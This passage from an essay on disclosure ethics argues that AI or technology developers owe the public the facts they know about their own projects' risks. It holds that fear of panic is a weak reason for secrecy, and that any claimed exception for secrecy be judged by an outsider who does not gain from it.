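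The risk of panic is a good reason to take care over how to tell people, and to tell them what they can do. It is a weaker reason for not telling them, because panic is also likely if they find out from a leak or an accident. *Warning shots* imagines the explanation that people who were never warned would get afterwards: "we just figured you were too stupid to understand". Developers are also badly placed to judge how much the public can bear, because they benefit from concluding that it can't bear much.

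The duty covers what a developer knows about its own project, and it also doesn't require anyone to frighten people. An advocate who thinks her campaign does more harm than good can stop without wronging anyone, as long as she isn't withholding facts that other people need.

"Whatever the sum says" is probably still too strong. Hardly anyone would insist on publishing a fact if publishing it would almost certainly kill thousands of people and keeping it secret would harm very few. But Yudkowsky could sincerely have claimed to be in that position in 2000, citing a nanotechnological war that did not come. A developer who wants to rely on the exception should have to persuade someone outside the project who does not gain from the secret, which requires disclosing the facts to that person.
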